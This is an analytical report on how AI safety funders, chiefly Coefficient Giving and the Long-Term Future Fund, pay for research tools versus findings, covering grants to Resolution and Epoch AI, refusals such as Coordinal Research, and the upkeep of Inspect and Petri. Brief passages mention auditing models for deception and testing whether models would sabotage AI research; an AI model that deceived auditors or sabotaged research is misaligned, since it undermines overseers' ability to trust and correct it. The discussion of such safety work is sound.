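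The evaluations call gave detailed criteria for benchmarks but presented the research on testing mainly as open questions. A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived but plenty of easy opportunities remained in the call's other two areas. The staff member was most excited about access and security for outside testers.

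The form of the call can't be the whole explanation, because the access section also listed things to build and still left obvious gaps. Benchmark papers were already familiar in academia, and the 2023 call had given many teams practice in making benchmarks. Few researchers had as much experience letting outsiders test a secret model securely.

A specification also helps only with tools the funder already knows it wants. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy knew it wanted better tests of agents. Neuronpedia, which was still a game at the time, would have been much harder to specify. But Open Philanthropy expected to fund some technical research outside its 21 areas, so an unusual tool could still have been funded.

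For the 2023 call, Open Philanthropy published the total, a selection of grants and separate pages for some of them. There seems to be no similar account of either 2025 call, so readers can't compare what Open Philanthropy asked for with what it funded. It described the technical call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding. A breakdown of the applications would show whether toolmakers applied and were turned down, or rarely applied, as the guide's examples might suggest.

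## Coefficient Giving in 2026: large research grants with infrastructure inside them

In its early-2025 calls, Coefficient Giving offered at most $5 million for a single grant. By September 2026 it had approved $160 million for one nonprofit, Resolution. The organisation was a few months old. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) had reported its launch in June under the name Sequent. Most of the money is for research, but some will pay for tools that Resolution chooses.

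The grant was part of a rapid expansion. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, towards an expected total of over $1 billion for the year. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made against global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It singled out these three in AI safety:

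| Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Technical safety research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Public data, benchmarks and research on AI's progress |

### What Resolution means to produce

Resolution's founders came from the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small research group that has since merged into Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, leads it. The founders want principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in training and testing will also behave well where nobody can control the conditions, such as on long real-world tasks. They think AI companies mostly react to problems, using methods that work but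 don't show when they will fail.

One of their goals is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training lasts long enough and uses enough data. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, is one method that might get such a guarantee. A game theorist might prove that the systems behave safely once each has settled on its best strategy. But the proof is useless if practical training never gets them to those strategies, and finding that out takes someone who studies how neural networks learn. Resolution expects many such gaps, so it wants both kinds of specialist in one organisation. It would prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

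All of this would produce findings, including negative ones, since Resolution also promises to look for evidence that alignment is hard. But it will have to write a lot of software too, because it is betting that AI models can soon do much of the research. Resolution's launch post describes some of this work as mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and programs that let a model check its work against a model from another family. Other groups could use these too, and Resolution hopes to share them where possible. However, AI companies may only give it access to their strongest models if its security is tight, and it doesn't yet know how much it could share under those conditions.

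The grant has a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs, not on whether it proves anything or whether anyone outside uses its software. That is reasonable for early theoretical work, where a funder that paid for each theorem would probably encourage researchers to prove easy ones. But under the published conditions, Resolution gets more money for growing, which it already has a strong incentive to do. It had set out to raise $100–150 million and to prepare for at least ten times more.

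### Letting researchers choose the tools

The clearest provision for tools is a small regranting budget inside the base. Resolution plans to spend it on good alignment research elsewhere and on "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". It hasn't published the amount or named the infrastructure. That could include things other than research tools, such as a discussion forum. Even 1 percent of the base would be about $1.1 million, nearly eight times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave Bryce Meyer, who maintained TransformerLens.

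A research group is in a good position to make these choices. Its staff quickly notice when a tool breaks on a new model, and they know which chores every team is doing separately. A program officer has to learn this from applications or interviews, and people who maintain free software don't always apply. Meyer applied after Neel Nanda suggested it. Resolution's founders also have grantmaking experience, since the institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund.

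The drawback of funding software "that we depend on" is that Resolution will know what theorists and people automating research need, but may never hear about the software that a team with quite different methods relies on. It might also favour a program written by its own staff or a former colleague. Nanda had a conflict of interest over TransformerLens too, but declared it on a public page where other people could comment. A grant made from inside another grant can easily be harder to trace, because Coefficient's database might show only one line for Resolution, and readers would have to rely on Resolution to publish the rest.

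Resolution will also compete with some of the groups it could support. In its launch post, it admits that a large organisation can raise money more easily than several small ones, and that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by hiring them. It first mentions regranting there as a possible way to offset the funding advantage. Regranting would help, but a small group that depends on Resolution's money has a reason to be careful about criticising Resolution.

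The advantages probably outweigh these risks when the budget is small. That would change if Coefficient made such budgets its main way of paying for shared software. Resolution could reduce the risk with little effort by publishing every regrant, the reason for it, and whether Resolution's own staff wrote or use the tool.

### Epoch AI: public data as the main product

Coefficient also funds infrastructure directly, including Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data about the progress of AI. Epoch's Benchmarking Hub gathers models' scores from their developers, outside testers and Epoch's own tests. Epoch also tracks the construction of large data centres, which gives an early indication of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing.

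In October 2025 Epoch added a combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to keep comparing the best models as individual benchmarks saturated. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. It can therefore stay useful after a benchmark like Cybench saturates, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. The 2025 calls mostly left out this kind of upkeep.

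Epoch's $68 million renewal comes to about $22.7 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave to all the benchmarks it funded through its 2023 call. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient's earlier grants, which add up to $25.1 million since June 2022. Only two of them, worth 11 percent of the money, mention a tool in their titles: $2.74 million for a public data-centre tracker and $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark. Another $600,000 was for computing power, and the rest was general support.

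So Epoch has as much freedom as Resolution to decide what to build, but Epoch gives away its main product. If it collects data that nobody wants, people won't visit, and Coefficient can see that before the next renewal. Resolution, however, could neglect shared infrastructure for years and still succeed at nearly everything Coefficient is paying for.

Coefficient published brief reasons for the renewal. It describes Epoch as a public source of truth on where AI is heading, and says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, with more benchmarking and data work and new programmes on the economics of AI. Coefficient doesn't divide the $68 million between tools and findings, and any division would be rough because researchers at Epoch use Epoch's data for their own reports.

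Some of Epoch's other income comes from the companies whose models it measures. It developed FrontierMath under an arrangement with OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profit mainly on its public research. When considering a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence, and it usually prefers work it can publish. These customers can tell Epoch what they find useful, but they also have a stake in how their models score. A large foundation grant makes it easier for Epoch to turn such customers down.

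### Why Coefficient is in a hurry

In its September statement, Coefficient gives two main reasons for making larger and faster grants: many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors may be coming. It also says staff time is the main limit on its work. Coefficient doesn't apply these three points to the choice between funding tools and funding findings, but they are all relevant to it.

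Short timelines favour projects that will be ready soon, and they weaken the case for long-lived tools much more than the case for benchmarks, which go out of date quickly anyway. Suppose a funder counts only the next three years. If a benchmark takes six months to build and stays useful for 20 months, about as long as Cybench did, all of its useful life would count. If a software library takes six months to build and could last ten years after that, only two and a half of those years would count, or a quarter of its useful life.

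Benchmarks may compare better with findings about particular models than this suggests, because testers can rerun them on new models. If developers released an important model every two months, a benchmark that lasted 20 months would yield about ten sets of results. A general theorem about training would not go out of date with each new model either, which is one argument for Resolution's approach, provided researchers prove it in time.

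Resolution fits awkwardly with the shortest timelines. It thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, yet its launch post set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years. It has started quickly, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that it was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. One of its newer teams studies what agents are and how they reason. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* acknowledges that this research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and says most AI safety work has the same problem. The team hopes AI will speed up its research.

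Coefficient considers most of its work worth doing even if transformative AI is still far off. One team, led by Claire Zabel, plans for it to arrive within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates. Coefficient does think money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The same is probably true for people building tools. Neuronpedia took about half a year to find out that researchers wanted something other than a game.

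The prospect of new donors also strengthens the case for building tools early, because a working library or database can serve every group those donors later fund. Coefficient makes a similar argument about organisations, which it wants to be ready to use the money well, but it says the amount and timing are unclear. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the possible new money at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

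The new money could shrink just as quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI. Epoch keeps part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to gain value when its work matters most. A crash could therefore hurt Epoch and its donors at the same time. Another commenter suggested that safety funding would matter much less after such a crash. That may be true of urgent research, but someone would still have to pay for a shared database's servers.

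### What scarce staff time does to small grants

Coefficient has tried to get more out of each grantmaker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. The Resolution grant took six weeks.

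This way of working favours large organisations. It would take 1,360 grants of $50,000 to match the Epoch renewal. Even if each took only a hundredth as long to investigate, together they would take more than 13 times as long as the renewal. Much of the software that researchers rely on needs grants of about $50,000 or less, so it can go unfunded even when everyone at Coefficient thinks it is useful. A regranting budget inside a large grant is one way to fund such software, because Resolution's staff do the small investigations instead. Coefficient hasn't said whether it intended this.

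*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, also argues that AI safety has too few grantmakers to spend the coming money well, especially on small projects. The site's founders planned a $1 million trial round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. Three of the five TransformerLens and Neuronpedia grants described earlier were in that range.

Coefficient's technical safety team has also looked for junior help by offering places through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists building infrastructure for the field among the fellows' possible tasks, along with investigating grants and drafting parts of future calls. The team was evidently interested in infrastructure work, though the page doesn't specify what kind.

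### What Coefficient has asked founders to build

In late 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, published *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a list of work that hardly anyone was doing. Most of its seven entries are for things to build.

| Gap on the list | What would fill it |
|---|---|
| Policy work in neglected countries | Advisers and advocates |
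| Better model specifications | Documents on how AI models should behave, and advocacy for them |
| Security at AI companies | Software for the companies |
| Dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use | Tools to detect and monitor it |
| Tension between companies or countries | De-escalation mechanisms, like the crisis communication system Catalink |
| AI incidents | Better tracking and reporting |
| International AI treaties | Technology to verify compliance |

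Two entries, the monitoring tools and the incident records, count as research tools. A good record of incidents would let researchers study how AI systems fail outside the laboratory. The security software is for AI companies. Muehlhauser wanted them to be able to develop and run their models in a confidential computing environment, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. He also wanted software for network routers that would help companies notice and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both would be valuable mainly for preventing theft.

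None of the seven entries is meant to produce a finding, whereas about two thirds of the example projects in the technical call from earlier in 2025 were. The two documents came from different teams, so the contrast may reflect the difference between governance and technical work more than a change of mind at Coefficient. A treaty needs working verification equipment, while a technical team can often make progress with a good experiment.

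Muehlhauser gives one main reason why the gaps persist, rather than arguing for each entry separately. Coefficient and other funders don't get promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. His remedy is active grantmaking, in which staff define a project, find a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. He thinks this has worked very well, but it takes much more staff time than assessing the applications that arrive. That is a particular problem for tools nobody has proposed, because they need the most staff time, which is Coefficient's scarcest resource.

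Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient launched with its September 2026 statement, takes this approach further. Coefficient's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have incident investigators, disease surveillance and independent auditors, and asks for people who will create research, technologies and institutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* described the call as covering technical AI safety "or the surrounding infrastructure". Coefficient also offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

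Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* is a list of initiatives, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. It is less restrictive than a normal call. Applicants can propose something else, such as an unusual tool, as long as the idea is directly connected to catastrophic risks from AI. Existing teams can also apply, even where others are already working on the problem.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists experience building complex software, hardware or security-critical systems among the backgrounds the funder finds exciting. It also warns founders that they will get little feedback on whether their work is helping, because nonprofits have no revenue to track and a catastrophe that didn't happen is hard to measure. Toolmakers get somewhat more feedback because they can see whether people keep using the tool, though Elicit showed that a popular tool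 may do little for the problem its funders cared about.

Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more for exceptional cases. Public benefit corporations can apply too. Even the smallest amount is more than three times the $60,000 a year implied by Meyer's rate for maintaining TransformerLens. Someone in Meyer's position would do better to propose a new team inside an existing organisation, which the same document also suggests. Several pieces of shared software could together justify a grant too large for any one of them.

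## Refusals, partial grants and what funders leave unexplained

Calls such as Project Tailwind show what a funder wants, but not what it does with the proposals it receives. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted 159 of 825 applications, or about 19 percent, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who wrote its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. They described several grants at length but named none of the 666 unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders can't tell how many of them wanted to build tools.

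### Why refusals stay private

Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, gave several reasons for this silence in *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023). The fund's assessment may include private information, and writing up a refusal takes staff time and can look like bullying. Other funders may also copy a published refusal without examining the project, so one highly subjective judgement could end an applicant's chances everywhere. That risk might deter people from applying.

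Those are good reasons, but the silence misleads other donors. Several told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. Zhang calls this problem adverse selection, meaning that better-informed funders have already examined and declined a disproportionate number of the projects still looking for money.

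Suppose a proposed tool isn't worth its cost, and each funder has a 20 percent chance of overrating it enough to fund it. A single funder will probably refuse, but if five consider it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 67 percent. The public may then read one enthusiastic writeup and never hear about the refusals.

Funders can also be wrong to refuse a project. Manifund tells its regrantors that Open Philanthropy sometimes passes on a good project because of reputational risk, missing information or error. Replying to Zhang, someone on Manifund's side cited Manifold, a prediction-market website that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the EA Bahamas programme both rejected before ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded it.

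The same reply used two imaginary sets of 100 projects to show when careful screening is worthwhile. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so a funder who backed them all would gain 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three −1,000 each, so backing them all would lose 1,000. Most research software probably resembles the first set, since a program nobody uses wastes money but does little other harm. The main exception is software that works so well that people building more powerful AI also want it.

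### What the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed

Zhang's post includes nine anonymised examples, mostly of refusals. The most common reason in these examples may have been that the fund had paid for the applicant's research before and found the results mediocre. In other cases the proposed research wasn't new, or the applicant had serious problems with competence or honesty. Zhang added that the fund usually refused applications for the less dramatic reason that the expected results didn't justify the cost. None of the nine examples is recognisably a proposal for a tool, though Zhang changed some details to protect people.

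At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and rated it from −5 to +5. Other managers sometimes added ratings, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives that threshold as 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August, when money was short. A tool with an average of 2.7 would have been refused in August, although the same score would have won a grant before the threshold rose.

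The same post describes 20 fictional grants, which Zhang and Parikh based on real applications picked at random from different levels of the ranking. None is for building software, a dataset or a benchmark. If one in seven applications had been for a tool, a random sample of 20 would have had less than a 5 percent chance of including none. Because Zhang and Parikh blended and altered the cases, this is only weak evidence that few toolmakers were applying. The list may also have discouraged some toolmakers. One commenter, writing from the viewpoint of someone who makes software, concluded from it that funding their own work might be a bad idea.

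*The grant decision boundary*, a later list of nine fictionalised cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, does include a tool. Three people wanted $65,000 to build a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models. The fund described their record, which included more than 25,000 test cases for public benchmarks, but didn't say who would use the new benchmark. It also didn't reveal which of the nine cases it had accepted, and a commenter complained about this.

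The managers' most open disagreement about infrastructure ended in a grant. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit, maintained about 15 projects, including a map of AI safety organisations and a website of answers for newcomers. It requested $99,330, mostly for staff. One manager strongly supported funding it, but two others who studied the request closely doubted that it met the standard for funding. They worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that mediocre websites would give newcomers a poor first impression of the field.

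Oliver Habryka wasn't especially keen on any single project in the bundle. But he had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help, and he believed that good infrastructure work often consists of support that is spread out and hard to see. The managers voted, and the grant passed. They generally leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, which helps tools with a single strong advocate. The objections were about this group's focus and quality, and nobody seems to have argued that infrastructure in general was a poor use of money.

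The LTFF fairly regularly offered applicants less than they asked for. Unless it published the original request, a reduced grant looks as if it met the request in full. The 2019 cut to Metaculus is public only because Habryka chose to explain it.

### RAISE, a course that people doubted

RAISE was a project to build an online course on AI safety. A course trains researchers rather than helping them with their research, so it isn't quite a tool, but the project raised the same questions about whether the product was needed and whether the team could make it.

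In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka gave his reasons for granting $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had previously asked for money to produce videos for RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of the product RAISE was developing and thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos, but left the choice to him. Habryka didn't explain his scepticism or mention any application from RAISE itself, so this isn't a documented refusal.

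Other people gave their reasons in answers to a forum question, *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*. One thought the project was promising but that its team had no experience in alignment research, and so taught obvious things instead of useful ones. Another remembered the team as inexperienced for such a difficult project. Two had doubts about the course itself: people capable of important contributions might not need one, and good mathematics courses already existed.

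The founder's *RAISE post-mortem* largely supports the criticism of the team. It describes a bachelor's student who had 10 to 15 hours a week, no dedicated co-founders and little technical understanding of AI safety. RAISE closed after its attempt at a study found no significant improvement. A stronger team might have written a better course but would still have had to find people who needed one.

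### Coordinal Research

The best-documented refusals to fund a tool concern software for automating AI safety research. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, who met through an incubator for new AI safety organisations, asked for money on Manifund in 2025 as Coordinal Research. Given a research plan, their main program gathered background information, wrote the code, evaluated the experiments and drafted a report. A second program, Seed, helped researchers turn a rough idea into a detailed plan and some starting code.

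Mehta and Thibodeau argued that AI agents were already speeding up work on making AI systems more capable, while safety researchers were slower to adopt them. Fitting new tools into research takes time, so safety researchers would fall further behind if they waited until the models were clearly good enough. The founders called this a bet on short timelines and admitted that nobody can time an exponential trend perfectly, but they preferred to be early.

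They also answered four objections:

- If models couldn't yet do whole projects, the software could still help with literature reviews, coding and data analysis, and would improve as the models did.
- Computing costs were about $100 per research question, without specialised chips. They expected this to rise and hoped AI companies and universities would donate computing power.
- Researchers might distrust automated work, so they would start with a small group and show results before offering the software more widely.
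- To avoid helping capabilities research, they would keep the core software private and give access only to vetted alignment researchers.

The answer on costs was the weakest. The founders themselves cited an OpenAI estimate that having a model try to replicate one machine-learning paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading.

Coordinal raised $125,062 through Manifund in six donations of $85,000, $25,000, $10,000, $5,000, $50 and $12. The transaction list on Mehta's profile doesn't name the donors. Mehta later recalled that the main backer had turned down an earlier pitch, then decided to donate after an introduction at a shared office and a carefully written email. Coordinal had planned to be a nonprofit but became a company, and the donations turned into a claim on future shares. If investors ever cash out, Manifund will return the donors' portion to their charitable balances.

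The LTFF refused the application because of the applicant's legal form. Thibodeau, posting as jacquesthibs, quoted a message in which the fund wrote that "we can't fund for-profits" and invited a new application from a nonprofit. The fund added that for-profits were generally a good thing and that other grantmakers could support them. Thibodeau's comment doesn't name the project, but it came after the Manifund proposal and almost certainly refers to Coordinal. The founders had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit, but this was too late for that round.

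The fund hadn't always followed this rule. It had backed Roam Research in 2019, but grants to companies had caused legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. Applicants like Coordinal can now apply to Lightcone Commons, which accepts for-profits. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor will accept them too.

By early 2026 Thibodeau had left, and Coefficient Giving had shown interest in a budget for an organisation that would automate the replication of research. Mehta asked for $1 million for a year, including funding for three engineers or researchers and $250,000 for computing. According to Mehta, Coefficient declined in April, citing too little research experience. Mehta and Thibodeau had also worked on pitches to Open Philanthropy's technical call, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other funders in 2025. None led to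 a grant, and there seems to be no public record of why.

Mehta had some strong technical results on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. Over about a month and $30,000 of computing, the system's average rose from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend Mehta asked to try the app couldn't work out how to use it. Newer models soon matched the RE-Bench results, and Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, made an early version of Coordinal's software redundant.

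Mehta has since concluded that AI companies build most tools of this kind by default, and faster than an outside group can. That is a better argument against the project than either documented refusal offers, but no funder is on record as having made it. The founders were right that models would soon be able to do much more research, but the same progress left their software with little advantage. The failure doesn't show what a well-funded team could have done, because $125,000, which also had to pay for computing and contractors, could not cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months.

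### The worry about speeding up AI capabilities

Coordinal's fourth answer shows a difficulty that many tools share. Software that runs experiments for a safety researcher will usually run them for anyone else, including someone trying to make models more powerful. Coordinal could reduce that risk by keeping its software private, but then fewer safety researchers would use it, and outsiders couldn't check or repair it.

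The LTFF took seriously the worry that funding safety work could advance AI capabilities. In one of Zhang's anonymised cases, the application was full of buzzwords and endorsements, but the managers couldn't distinguish the proposed work from ordinary capabilities research. The fund did give $40,000 to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues acknowledged that better steering could make models more commercially useful and so speed up AI development. They found such decisions difficult, though Zhang guessed that this grant was the right choice.

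Both cases concern research rather than tools. For a tool, much depends on whether AI companies already have something as good. If they do, releasing another version will hardly speed the companies up, but it will help safety researchers only if those researchers can't get the companies' version or need something different. Coordinal was in roughly this position by 2026. Commercial products had overtaken its software, so the software posed little extra danger but also offered little extra benefit. A tool made for a task that only safety researchers care about is easier to defend.

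### Which reasons have a tool behind them

Funders could have many reasons for turning down a tool, but the public record supports only some of them with an actual case.

| Reason | Documented tool case |
|---|---|
| Doubtful adoption | No refusal. Habryka had this worry about Foretold but funded it |
| Weak or inexperienced team | Coordinal, by Mehta's account of Coefficient's decision |
| Overlap with an existing tool | No full refusal. It was one concern when the LTFF cut the Metaculus grant |
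| Possible help to AI capabilities | None |
| Better suited to commercial money | None on the merits. The LTFF refused Coordinal because of its legal form |
| Below the funding bar | None confirmed. The $65,000 benchmark was close, but the verdict is unpublished |

Coordinal was refused funding twice, reportedly without any objection to the idea of building tools. Two refusals of one project are far too few to show that funders rarely object on those grounds. The high bars in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call applied to areas of research, and they didn't rule out funding for those areas.

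Writeups of approved grants make the arguments for tools look more persuasive than they are. Suppose ten applicants argue that their software will save researchers time, and this convinces grant managers in two cases. Readers will see those two cases but not the eight in which the argument failed. They also can't tell whether it failed because the software seemed unnecessary or because the applicants seemed unlikely to finish it.

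Even when funders approve a tool grant, the argument for the tool may have had little influence. The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 to create language-model tools for alignment research, a goal close to Coordinal's. In their account of the grant, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues praised the published findings of Smith's team on sparse autoencoders but didn't discuss the tools. Smith's earlier research may have mattered more to the managers than the tools did.

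*Find funding fast* notes that the large funds distribute their money privately, so more public applications would help. The funding database grantmaking.ai plans to publish every application, review and decision in its trial round, including refusals. The trial should show whether Zhang was right to fear that public criticism would keep promising people from applying. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, by contrast, promises reports only on what the new fund supports.

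## The argument that tools are public goods

Most reasons given in grant writeups are about a particular builder or product. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, came closer to a general case for funding tools when he called AI safety infrastructure a set of public goods. Economists have a precise version of this argument, and it supports some kinds of spending on tools much better than others.

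### When a shared tool is worth its cost

A laptop is worth making if one buyer values it at more than it costs. A public good serves many people at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a condition. A society should supply a public good up to the point where

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ = C,

where B₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first user, Bₙ is what it is worth to the last of n users, and C is what that unit costs.

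Suppose 40 research groups use a free software library. A maintainer costs $90,000 a year, and the work is worth $5,000 a year to each group. Together the groups gain $200,000, so the maintainer is worth hiring. But no group will pay $90,000 for a benefit of $5,000. They could split the bill at $2,250 each, but a group that refused could still download the library, so each has a reason to leave the payment to the others. A donor can solve this by paying the whole $90,000.

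The condition applies to each addition separately. If a second maintainer would benefit each group by only $1,500 a year, the extra benefit would total $60,000 and the extra cost would be another $90,000, so the donor should fund only one maintainer.

A real funder would struggle to make this calculation, because nobody knows figures like the $5,000. Groups that hope to get the library for free have a reason to exaggerate its value, and groups that expect to be charged have a reason to understate it. Meeting the condition also isn't enough to justify funding. The library returns about $2.20 per dollar spent, so a funder whose other options return $5 should choose those instead.

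### What separates tools from findings

Findings are public goods too, since anyone can read a published result. If 40 groups would each gain $5,000 from learning whether a method works, a $90,000 study is as good a purchase as a year of tool maintenance. Being a public good is therefore not enough reason to fund tools over findings.

Research findings are arguably purer public goods than tools. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on the theory, gives the usual strict definition, under which additional people can use a pure public good at zero marginal cost. A theorem fits that definition, but most tools don't, because more users create more work for their maintainers.

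Inspect Evals is a free library of tests for AI models. In September 2025 it held more than 90 evaluations, and its users included METR and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Arcadia Impact, which managed the library, asked for $50,000 on Manifund because the work was growing with the number of users and contributors. The code is a public good because another person can download it without adding to the maintainers' work, but the maintainers' time is not, because they have to answer each bug report and review each piece of code that a volunteer submits. Arcadia expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond within a few days.

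Some of the work would have been necessary even if the number of users had stayed the same. The evaluations depend on other people's software, and when that software changes, an evaluation can stop working or give different results without anyone noticing. Hosted tools like Neuronpedia have a further cost, the computing power used by each visitor who runs a model.

Tools also bring their makers less academic reward. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *How Open Source Software Is Transforming Biomedicine* (2024) describes the problem in biology, where the foundation has funded a lot of software. Scientists mark achievements with milestone papers, usually about results, but software improves through many small releases, and the students who write it often graduate and leave. Arcadia saw the same weakness in AI safety, where researchers who publish an evaluation have too little incentive to do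 the slow checking that would make it reliable enough for testing a model before release.

A better form of the argument therefore compares what something is worth with how much of it people would supply without grants. Universities reward findings with jobs and reputations, which gives researchers some reason to produce them without a grant. Repairs and checking are probably more undersupplied, because they seldom lead to a paper. The argument is much weaker for new benchmarks, because their builders usually get a paper.

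### Tools that governments and laboratories release anyway

The hypothetical library has 40 users who benefit equally. If one of them gained $100,000 a year from it, that user would hire the maintainer itself and the other 39 would use the library for free. Governments and AI companies often benefit on this scale. When a grant pays for something they would have funded anyway, it mainly frees their money for other purposes, which economists call crowding out.

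The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed software for testing AI models and published its own, Inspect, in May 2024. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. AISI has since released guidance and code for the surrounding infrastructure, such as secure places to run untrusted programs. It says every serious evaluation team had been developing this infrastructure from scratch.

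A donor who paid for a rival to Inspect in 2024 would probably have wasted the money. It is less clear who should pay for Inspect's upkeep. The package page for *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, released in September 2026, still lists the UK AI Security Institute as the author. But Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, has founded the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, so the institute and Meridian apparently share responsibility for it.

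Inspect Evals has had more trouble with funding. AISI had been paying Arcadia to manage the library since January 2025. That autumn, Arcadia asked for money to raise its staffing from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. Instead, AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced it to 1.2. Manifund's regrantors covered the $50,000 shortfall, and Arcadia expected the money to bring the team up to about 3 until the end of November. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the library was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions.

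The regrantors don't seem to have crowded out the government here, since AISI had settled on the smaller budget before they paid. At the next negotiation, though, an office under pressure to save money may offer less because it knows donors covered the last shortfall. There seems to be no study of how often this happens with AI safety software. The comments also suggest that funders can get stuck in much the same way as the 40 groups, since everyone agreed that the library deserved far more money but hoped that someone else would provide it.

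By November 2026 another nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining Inspect Evals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The library had grown to more than 200 evaluations. Generality Labs accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, but anyone can add an entry to a register that points to an evaluation they host themselves. This should limit the central team's workload, but it leaves more of the upkeep to authors, who already had too little reason to do it.

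Donors have also paid for work on Inspect itself. On Manifund, one contributor reported working for seven months instead of the planned two and getting 56 changes accepted, half of them to Inspect's core program. Meridian later based one of its packages on some of this work. The funding was good value if AISI and Meridian would otherwise have left the work undone, but much less so if they would have done it themselves a few months later.

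The AI company Anthropic built an auditing tool called Petri and released it in October 2025. A user describes a behaviour to look for, and an AI model called the auditor tests another model in simulated conversations. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts for problems such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had its own reasons to build the tool. AISI has also used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

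In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). It wanted people throughout the industry to regard the results as neutral, which is hard to achieve when a company maintains the test for its own models. A laboratory therefore can't easily provide an independent maintainer, however much it spends. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention who will pay Meridian. If donors do, they may be covering costs that Anthropic would have met, since it still needs the tool. Donors could ask the companies that use Petri to contribute, although Meridian would look less neutral if most of its money came from those companies.

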